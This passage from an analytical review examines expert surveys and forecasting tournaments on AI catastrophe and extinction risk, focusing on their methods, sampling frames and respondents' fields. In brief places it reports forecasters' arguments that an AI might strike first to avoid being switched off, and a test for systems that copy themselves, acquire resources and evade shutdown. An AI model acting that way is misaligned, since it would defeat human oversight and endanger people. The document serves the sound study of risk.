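The team recruited by emailing people from a database it had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a self-nomination form online and approaching people through professional networks. Of the 826 people it invited directly or after a nomination, 163 took part, a response rate of 20%. The other 109 participants, 40% of the panel, came through the form and the networks. No response rate can be calculated for them because nobody knows how many people saw the call.

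The open form is a serious weakness in a study of how worried experts are, because it let anyone with the right background who cared about AI risk volunteer. The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, went to named people and did not mention risk in the invitation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned than their peers. They could check this by comparing the volunteers' estimates with those of the people they invited, but they report no such comparison.

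The entry requirements probably had a similar effect. An expert needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as work on AI governance or in an AI research lab, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Almost all (98.9%) qualified through their role. People who have looked at AI risk and found it unimportant seldom make a career of it, so such a panel will contain few of them. But its members have at least thought about AI risk, unlike many of the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

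Letting experts rate only the risks they knew about may have raised the figures further. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be especially concerned about their own specialty, and researchers who study disinformation, for example, have usually chosen the subject because it seems dangerous to them. Without this rule, though, people would have rated subjects they knew little about. A useful compromise would have been to ask everyone for a quick estimate of every risk and then compare the specialists' estimates with everyone else's.

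Saeri and colleagues also list as limitations that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America and that the answers are a snapshot of a fast-changing field. They stress that the panelists are specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasts. They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They accept that this may make the probabilities less reliable, since specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

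## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

The specialists on Saeri and colleagues' panel had no track record as forecasters and no reward for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to fix both problems by giving experts and superforecasters the same tightly defined questions, and by rewarding accuracy or tracking it over several years. Superforecasters have done well with this method on political and economic questions a year or two ahead. It is poorly suited to existential risk, as Karger and colleagues warned in March 2022, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Three months later, the institute used a modified version of the method to study existential risk.

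### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These counts must be swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, more than the 80 listed.

Participants went through four stages. They made their own forecasts, then refined them in teams. The two groups began to argue with each other only after the first round of teamwork. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The institute gave prizes for good explanations as well as good forecasts, to encourage people to share arguments that would make others more accurate.

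A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Perhaps no event in recorded history meets that definition. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, but they took decades. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, so the term covered outcomes in which a few thousand people survived.

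| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction by AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% vs. 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to kill nearly everyone (0.38% vs. 0.074%). Hadshar describes the second difference as roughly a factor of ten, but in the published medians it is about a factor of five by 2100 and three by 2050.

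The teams' written arguments help explain why forecasters rated extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Doubters wrote that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. They also expected people to defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might strike first to avoid being switched off, or use up resources that humans need, and that it might need to succeed only once.

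Superforecasters gave AI risk high priority even though they put its probability at only 0.38%. Before and after the tournament, participants divided an imaginary $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. They also divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody had yet spent anything on these dangers. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only in that exercise, and only in the survey after the tournament.

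Hadshar also reports that superforecasters raised their forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The comparison is unreliable because the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question, in the wording Hadshar gives, was about "human extinction" and named no cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks*. If they read the follow-up literally, the assumption may have barely changed their forecast.

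### Scoring forecasts for 2100

The institute could check short-range forecasts against what happened, but for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of other experts and superforecasters, scoring higher the closer these predictions were. Someone who guessed that the AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be 10% was off by two percentage points. The hope is that people who are good at predicting other careful forecasters are also good at predicting events. Hadshar cites some evidence that this skill is associated with accuracy over short periods, but whether the same is true over decades is unknown.

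People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. In the top fifth, the median was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% in the full groups. If the score does indicate long-range accuracy, these lower estimates deserve extra weight.

One reason for caution about this result is that the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so part of the score may reflect how well participants know each other. The score is also based on guesses about other people's forecasts, so it doesn't directly reward being right about extinction.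 If all the forecasters shared an error, a participant could get a perfect score by predicting that error accurately.

### Four months of argument

The two sides hardly changed each other's views. In the abstract of their journal paper, which appears on Philip Eyrikson Tetlock's Wharton School profile page, Karger and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Ideal reasoners would have moved closer after pooling their evidence, they say, but real people indulge this tendency, especially when a forecast is so long-range that they don't risk the embarrassment of being checked. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried others were about the long range.

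The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because a person who honestly expects dangerous AI around 2050 will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is better evidence, since the most worried participants misjudged their colleagues' opinions, which the institute could check, but they could still be right about the risk from AI.

Other explanations are more mundane. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted he was unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped in 2022. Others recalled that participants were putting in less effort by the time the two groups met.

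### What would change their minds?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up that gave people more time and a single subject. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them. Because the institute picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups cannot show how common either view is.

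The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read background material on the case for AI risk, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's position.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below 1 million. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public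 reacted after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' mean forecast fell, though, from 0.54% to 0.46%. At the end, the highest forecast among sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

Both camps could summarise each other's arguments well, which counts against Alexander's suggestion that they had not had time to understand them.

#### The search for cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked what evidence would change people's minds. They and the participants collected about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and might change someone's view of the risk by 2100. They turned 33 of these into forecasts that took about ten minutes each and studied four in more depth. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how high they would then put the risk.

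In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is 25%, as it must be for anyone whose beliefs are consistent. For at least half of each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found a crux about as informative as this one or more so. They calculate that such a crux is worth about 5% to 10% as much as learning with certainty whether the catastrophe will occur.

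One of the best cruxes for bringing the camps together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

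The measure cannot show that nothing before 2030 matters much to the dispute, because a crux can score zero even if one of its outcomes would halve the disagreement. Suppose Ann puts the risk at 20% and Bob at 1%, and they agree that a test has an even chance of finding dangerous abilities. Ann would move to 30% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one, and Bob would move to 2% or 0%. The gap between them would be either 28 points or 10, which averages to 19, the same as before the test. If two people's forecasts are consistent, the average gap can fall only when they also disagree about how likely the result is.

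The content of the cruxes is more informative than their scores. Sceptics distrusted long chains of theory but said that a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. Concerned participants said that several more years of progress without such behaviour would reassure them. Otherwise, the concerned group cared most about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and attempts by AI to gain power. The economic effects of AI over the next few years, though often debated in public, were weak cruxes for both groups. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a strong crux for both.

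#### A dispute about when

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

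The disagreement seems to be largely about timing, which the abstract of the study's journal version (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), on the Wharton School page, also emphasizes. But the thousand-year question covered both a longer period and milder outcomes than an existential catastrophe. Answers to a separate question suggest that the longer period matters more. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

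The two groups gave different dates partly because they started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be as bad for humans as humans were for those animals. Eight weeks of argument did little to change either assumption. Several sceptics called their own estimates too high for comfort, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", so the label "sceptic" is slightly misleading.

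### One in how many?

An experiment from the 2022 project gives reason to doubt that people can tell small probabilities apart and write them down, as all these forecasts require. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates as well as the tournament's participants, and the graduates' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, a drop that would turn 2% into one in tens of millions.

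The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it cannot show which change affected the responses. A percentage box draws people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, while a blank after "1 in", just below a line about lightning, draws them towards very large numbers. Ezra Karger, who co-led the tournament research, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the published figures may be too high or too low.

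The AI authors in the AI Impacts survey, whose median answer was 5%, might also have said one in ten million if someone had mentioned lightning first. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt this, besides the one about rounding mentioned earlier.

Grace first points out that if 5% really means something below 1%, the many higher answers, such as 10% or 50%, also need explaining. It would be strange if they were all muddled attempts to write a tiny number. This seems right, since confusion about decimals might explain a cluster of answers at 1% but could hardly explain why 47% of respondents gave 10% or more.

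Grace also notes that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and that its size is surprising. She adds that even if others replicated it with people trained in mathematics, they would still have to show that the lower answers were more reliable. That is fair, but nobody has shown that the higher answers are more reliable either.

Her last argument is that people who think about AI for longer will come across other improbable events. If comparing AI risk with such events permanently cut estimates by a factor of a million, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should give far lower estimates than everyone else. In the survey, they gave similar or somewhat higher ones. This argument is weaker, since people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and their estimates could stay high whatever effect the comparisons had.

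The tournament's superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million, to extinction by AI by 2030, so practised forecasters will go far below 1% when they believe the risk is that low. The surveyed AI researchers have no such practice. The experiment doesn't invalidate their 5% as an answer to the question they saw, but it makes it harder to believe that they would defend 5% against 0.5%.

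### A panel that answers every month

Unlike a tournament, which captures opinion once, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025. Researchers can therefore see who changes their mind and, as the forecast dates pass, whose predictions were right. According to Murphy and colleagues, the panel began with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency.

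In the first three surveys, experts took a median of 44 minutes and wrote out their reasons. For quantities such as electricity use, they gave a middle forecast, a number they thought the true value had a 25% chance of falling below, and a number they thought it had a 75% chance of falling below. This let the researchers separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Arvind Narayanan, who with Kapoor argues that governments should not base policy on probabilities of existential risk, co-wrote the paper. This is consistent with his argument because most LEAP questions concern things that people will be able to measure within a few years.

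The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about major risks and used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Respondents answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
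|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The 2030 increase is still the smallest in percentage points, at under one point, because the starting figure is so low.

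The comparison also does not show how much risk faster progress would cause. Respondents may have assumed that a world with rapid progress by 2030 would differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between countries. The institute acknowledges that its scenarios only partly identify the extra risk. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before a tenth of humanity had died.

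The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Part of this difference comes from how respondents classified catastrophes. Some thought AI would be so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics as separate. The first group could count an AI-assisted pandemic as an AI catastrophe, while the second could count it as a biological one.

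The median expert gave a 62% chance that the much smaller disaster mentioned earlier, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, would happen by the end of 2050. If it does happen, experts put the chance of its coming by 2031 at 25% and by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying 50% by 62% gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035. Respondents most often expected the disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. These are mostly extensions of familiar accidents and crimes, so a person can confidently expect such a disaster and still find the death of 800 million people far-fetched.

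### A vote share reported as a probability

A single overall figure would require a risk estimate for LEAP's moderate scenario, which falls between the slow and rapid ones, and a weight for each of the three. An early LEAP result seemed to supply the weights. In a paper released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

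The experts had to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, not estimate how likely each scenario was. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and that the majority would correctly choose another scenario. That expert would write 23% but put the chance of rapid progress near zero.

The expected share of panellists voting "rapid" equals the probability of rapid progress in the special case where all the panellists will agree in 2030 about what has happened. A 23% chance of rapid progress then means a 23% chance that everyone votes "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does, so the expected vote share is also 23%. The more likely the panel is to split, the less one can infer about the probability from the expected vote share. A split seems likely because some experts will probably still be arguing about what counts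 as rapid.

Readers on an online forum spotted the error, and by 25 November the institute had changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Asking experts to predict a vote is unusual but sensible, because no instrument measures which of three long descriptions fits the world best, and a vote settles the question. But the 23% cannot be used as the weight on the rapid-progress risk forecasts that LEAP collected in 2026.

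### Which forecasts can be scored?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups still did badly on some questions. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Near-term accuracy therefore gives no clear reason to trust one group over the other on AI risk, and it might not carry over to forecasts for 2100 anyway.

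Nobody could score the extinction forecasts if extinction happened, and if it doesn't happen, the result will barely distinguish the groups. Superforecasters gave about a 98% chance that 2100 would arrive without an AI catastrophe, and AI experts gave 88%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. For 2030 the ratio is 1.003 to 1. A catastrophe by 2100 would favour the experts by more than five to one. Confirming a collapse under Rosenberg and colleagues' definition would take a million years, because the collapse has to last that long.

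LEAP's catastrophe forecasts are also conditional, since each assumes one of two scenarios for AI progress. At most one scenario will occur, so the forecasts for the other will not apply. If progress is moderate, none of the forecasts will apply.

The forecast of a smaller disaster is much easier to test. Experts gave it a 62% chance and the public 35%, so whether or not the disaster happens, the result will favour one forecast over the other by about 1.7 to 1, and it may be known within a decade. But people may disagree about whether AI caused the deaths or losses. A similar problem arose with another question in the same wave, on which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners'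 access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released them.

Most of the cruxes from 2023 will resolve by 2030. Researchers can then ask the 22 participants for new forecasts and check whether the sceptics and the concerned have updated as much as they said they would.

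## Which fields the respondents come from

The experts in these studies include machine learning researchers, economists, engineers at AI companies, think-tank staff and specialists in nuclear risk. Most research teams report where their respondents work, where they publish or which risks they know about, but few have published how many came from each academic discipline.

The earliest polls had less need to count respondents by field. For an article published in 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked, among other things, about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe Michie's poll and report a larger one of their own from 2012 and 2013 that asked respondents for their main academic discipline. Later teams looked for experts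 more widely but mostly did not ask for their discipline. For example, the survey behind Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reached 1,013 experts in the United States through a deliberately varied list of conferences.

### Discipline, employer and venue

| Study | How the team found its experts | What it reported about field | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
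| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Three conferences, a Greek professional association and a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors | Main academic discipline | 107 computer science, 20 philosophy, 14 psychology or cognitive science, 10 mathematics or physics, 6 other engineering, 3 biology or neuroscience, 9 other, 1 none |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Specialists in particular risks, plus superforecasters | Risk area | 59 in AI, nuclear or biological risk, 15 in existential risk generally, 88 superforecasters |
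| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at five AI conferences and in one journal | Publication venue, area of AI | 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of preprints under four computer science headings | Type of employer, highest degree | 77% universities or research organisations, 23% industry or government |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences | Employment status and sector | 1,013 in all, not counted by discipline |
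| LEAP, from 2025 | Prominent people in four groups | A mixture of discipline, employer and subject | 76 computer scientists, 76 industry, 68 economists, 119 policy |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Invitations, nominations by peers, an open form and professional networks | Type of employer, risks they said they knew about | 102 universities, 54 other research organisations, 12 government, 9 frontier AI companies, 50 other companies and organisations |

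The third column mixes several meanings of "field". If a physicist worked for a leading AI company and published at NeurIPS, Müller and Bostrom's form would have recorded them as a physicist. LEAP would probably count them as an industry expert, Saeri and colleagues as an employee of a frontier AI company, and Grace and colleagues as a NeurIPS author. All of these descriptions are correct, but only the first would help a reader count the physicists who took part.

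### Where someone did count disciplines

Of the 170 responses to Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, 63% came from people in computer science and 12% from philosophers. Probably slightly fewer than 170 people responded, because anyone who belonged to two of the invited groups answered once but was counted in both.

The survey includes philosophers largely because of whom Müller and Bostrom invited. One of their four groups had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in 2011. The survey had 20 philosophers in total, so even if all of them came from that conference, most of its 43 responses were from people who were not philosophers. This is a reason for caution about any study that reports its respondents' venues but not their fields.

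Willingness to reply then changed the mix a second time.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Share of invitations | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 16% | 25% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 20% | 42% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 | 46% | 15% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 18% | 17% |

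People from the conferences received 36% of the invitations and sent 68% of the responses. They knew the organisers, which Müller and Bostrom think explains their higher response rates. The Greek association, whose members are published AI researchers, received the most invitations and sent the fewest responses. If response rates had been equal, the sample would have contained more ordinary technical researchers and presumably a larger share of computer scientists.

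Respondents chose their discipline from a list of eight options, including "none". The list had no separate option for lawyers, historians, economists or sociologists, who would have had to tick "other academic discipline". Nine respondents ticked that option, so at most nine responses, or about 5%, came from those four fields.

The AI Impacts survey has no comparable figure. It asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, which distinguishes vision researchers from language researchers but not computer scientists from statisticians. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Most of them are probably computer scientists or in closely related fields, because these conferences mainly publish technical work, but neuroscientists, physicists and economists publish there too. Grace and colleagues also mention a 2023 survey by the polling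 firm Generation Lab, in which all 216 respondents were computer science professors.

The University College London list is more mixed, but the only indication of how many respondents work outside AI is a question about how much their job involves it. About a fifth answered "somewhat", 4.7% "slightly" and 32 people "not at all", so roughly a thousand respondents work partly or wholly on something else. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report what that other work is, so these respondents could be chemists, sociologists, or computer scientists who also work on databases. The paper reports that 71% of respondents have doctorates, but not in which subjects.

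### Pew's 21 conferences

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, had the same difficulty as the London team because nobody keeps a list of AI experts. Its researchers collected the names of everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. In *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, Pew senior researcher Brian Kennedy explains that the team wanted a range of perspectives. It counted people who worked on the business uses, social impacts or ethics of AI as experts, along with those who worked on the technology itself.

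The list includes NeurIPS and the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, both of which AI Impacts also used. It adds three conferences on ethics and fairness, the kind of venue that Margaret Mitchell complained AI Impacts had left out. It also includes trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and meetings about AI in health care, finance and government. Only one event, a University of Missouri conference on government policy and law, has law in its title, and no title refers to epidemics, nuclear weapons or disasters.

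Pew identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States and invited the 7,933 for whom it found email addresses. The first 600 invitations brought very few replies. Pew then waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation and, after a small experiment, offered a $25 gift card. About 13% of those invited completed the survey. Two opening questions excluded anyone who lived abroad or whose work had nothing to do with AI.

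Technical researchers could be a majority of the 7,933 people even though most of the 21 conferences are not technical. For conferences that publish their papers, such as NeurIPS, Pew Research Center collected every author's name, and a large technical conference has thousands of authors. For the others, it could collect only the names of advertised speakers, who are far fewer. Pew names the conferences in its methodology but does not report how many people came from each.

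According to the survey's methodology, the appendix *Demographic makeup of AI experts surveyed* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) profiles the experts by gender, race and ethnicity, employment status and sector. This does not settle which fields they come from, because sector separates universities from companies but not the lawyers and engineers within a university.

Even a count by discipline would not have shown whether Pew had too few lawyers, because nobody knows what share of AI experts are lawyers. In its surveys of the public, Pew gives extra weight to answers from groups that are underrepresented compared with the census. It had no such benchmark for experts, so it left their answers unweighted. Kennedy says the results represent only the people who responded.

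### Groups fixed in advance

The organisers of LEAP and the 2022 tournament decided beforehand which kinds of expert they wanted, so their samples include people who mostly wouldn't appear on a list of people who publish on AI.

LEAP's 68 economists are a fifth of its 339 experts, and no other study in the table counts economists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 54 of the economists are professors, as are 41 of the 76 computer scientists. The other two groups, industry and policy, are defined by employer and subject rather than by discipline. Of the 76 industry members, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The groups can overlap. An economist at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, could reasonably belong to either the economists or the policy group, and a computer scientist at OpenAI to either the computer scientists or industry.

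The policy group is the largest, with 119 people, and its name reveals the least about its members' disciplines. They come from organisations such as Brookings, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, which employ lawyers, political scientists, engineers and former officials. LEAP may well include several experts on nuclear strategy or international law in this group.

The 2022 tournament grouped its specialists by the danger they studied. Grace and colleagues report that the forecasts of extinction by AI came from 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, 15 in existential risk generally, and 88 superforecasters. They don't divide the 59 further, but the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts was five people, as given in the previous section. This suggests that there were roughly 25 AI experts and somewhat over 30 specialists in nuclear and biological risk combined. The nuclear and biological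 specialists are the only experts on other catastrophes whom any study in the table identifies as a group.

Specialists in the same risk area may come from different disciplines. A specialist in biological risk might be an epidemiologist, a virologist, a doctor or an analyst who has only worked on policy. The superforecasters could come from any profession.

### A panel chosen by subject

Saeri and colleagues defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge, experience or research on harms from AI, so a lawyer could qualify as well as an engineer. They tried to recruit a mix of technical, policy, risk-management and ethics experts, but do not report how many of each they recruited.

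The demographic supplement to the study covers region, type of organisation, gender and the risks experts said they knew about, but has no question on discipline. Of the 227 experts who named a type of organisation, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations and 4% (nine people) at frontier AI companies.

Missing answers make these percentages less certain than they appear. The study's figure of 79% of experts from Europe or North America covers only the 211 who gave a region. The other 61 left it blank, so the share of the whole panel could be anywhere from 61% to 84%.

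The closest information the supplement gives on respondents' fields is the list of risks that each expert claimed to know about. For example, 155 people claimed to know about failures of governance. These counts show which risks the panel thinks about, but they are poor evidence of training. The weapons and cyberattacks category, which 84 people claimed, covers everything from malicious software to autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the 84 could all be computer security engineers or could include a dozen experts on arms control.

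### Who could have received an invitation

The mix of fields depends heavily on the sampling frame, as two hypothetical researchers illustrate. One is a historian of nuclear crises who has written two books about AI in military command. The other is an epidemiologist who once co-wrote a machine learning paper on predicting outbreaks and has never thought about AI as a danger.

A historian who publishes work on AI in books could not have taken part in the AI Impacts survey, because books did not count towards eligibility. The University College London team would have found the historian only through a preprint filed under one of the four subject headings it searched. The team did not search the archive's "computers and society" heading, where authors often file work on the social effects of AI, but authors can give a paper several headings, so the search will still have picked up some of this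 work. To qualify for Pew's survey, the historian would have had to live in the United States and speak at one of the 21 conferences Pew used.

By contrast, the historian would easily have qualified for the Delphi study, where anyone with a record of work on AI risk could apply. The historian might also have qualified for LEAP's policy group, and for the tournament as a nuclear specialist.

One co-authored paper is enough to put an epidemiologist on the London list and, if it appeared at NeurIPS in the right year, on the AI Impacts list. The Delphi study would have rejected the same person for lack of work on AI risk. Author lists select people by the methods they use, while panels on AI risk select them by the subject they worry about. Neither targets people who have spent a career on catastrophes and only recently turned to AI, though the tournament's approach comes close.

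Saeri and colleagues also used nomination by peers. If the first people invited include nobody from a field, their nominations are unlikely to add anyone from it.

The choice of sampling frame also affects nationality and gender. About 39% of the AI Impacts respondents whose region is given in the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence took their first degree in Asia. On the Delphi panel, 8% of those who gave a region were in Asia. The two measures differ, since many people study in one region and work in another, but the gap is large. Machine learning is practised worldwide, whereas much of the paid work on AI risk is in Europe and North America, where the Delphi team's contacts were probably concentrated too.

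Women made up around a tenth of the authors surveyed by AI Impacts, 18% of the London respondents and 26% of the Delphi panel. The share is higher in samples that extend beyond technical AI research, though recruitment may explain part of that. Pew made a particular effort to recruit a diverse sample, including from the meetings of groups such as Women in ML and Black in AI at NeurIPS.

### Few recorded or few present

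A field can be missing from the published counts because none of its members took part or because nobody asked respondents their field. The next table separates what the studies counted from weaker signs that people from a field took part. Several of these signs come from the Delphi paper, which lists many of the panellists as co-authors and gives their affiliations.

| Field | Published counts | Other signs of participation |
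|---|---|---|
| Economics | 68 in LEAP | None needed |
| Philosophy | 20 in Müller and Bostrom's survey | A Delphi co-author in the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria |
| Nuclear strategy | Part of the tournament's 59 specialists | Possibly some of the 84 Delphi experts on weapons and cyberattacks |
| Epidemiology | Possibly part of the same 59, under biological risk | Possibly scientists on the London list who apply AI to disease |
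| Law | None; at most 9 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, under "other" | Delphi co-authors at a law practice and at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society |
| History and sociology | None; at most the same 9 | Social scientists on the London list, number unknown |
| Disaster research | None | Two Delphi co-authors at a centre for human factors, which studies how people and technical systems work together |

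Affiliations are an unreliable guide to respondents' fields, because most don't show a person's field. About 40 of the Delphi co-authors call themselves independent, and others give only a university. The entry for Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist, reads "University of Bristol". The panel therefore probably includes more lawyers or psychologists than the list suggests, though how many more is unknown.

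The evidence that few people from these fields took part is strongest for Müller and Bostrom, who asked all respondents their field and found at most nine lawyers, historians, economists and sociologists. The evidence for the AI Impacts survey is indirect but good. Historians and scholars of disasters seldom write papers for machine learning conferences, so there are unlikely to be many among the 2,778 respondents.

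The available evidence does not establish that such fields are absent from the London, Pew and Delphi studies. Each sampling frame could have included dozens of lawyers or sociologists, and the claim that "no historians were asked" about AI risk is probably wrong about at least one of the studies. A varied list of conferences or employers does not prove that the studies were interdisciplinary either, because it does not show how many respondents came from each discipline.

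Future surveys could easily record which fields their respondents come from. Müller and Bostrom used one multiple-choice question, but it offered too few options to separate law from history. A longer list would fix this, and separate questions about the subject of a person's highest degree and the subject they work on now would identify respondents such as physicists at AI companies and epidemiologists with one machine learning paper.

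## Whether answers differ between fields and communities

Few surveys recorded their respondents' disciplines, but several sorted people into groups and asked each group the same question. Differences in the groups' answers may come from what their members studied, how researchers recruited them, or whom they work with.

### Specialists and superforecasters

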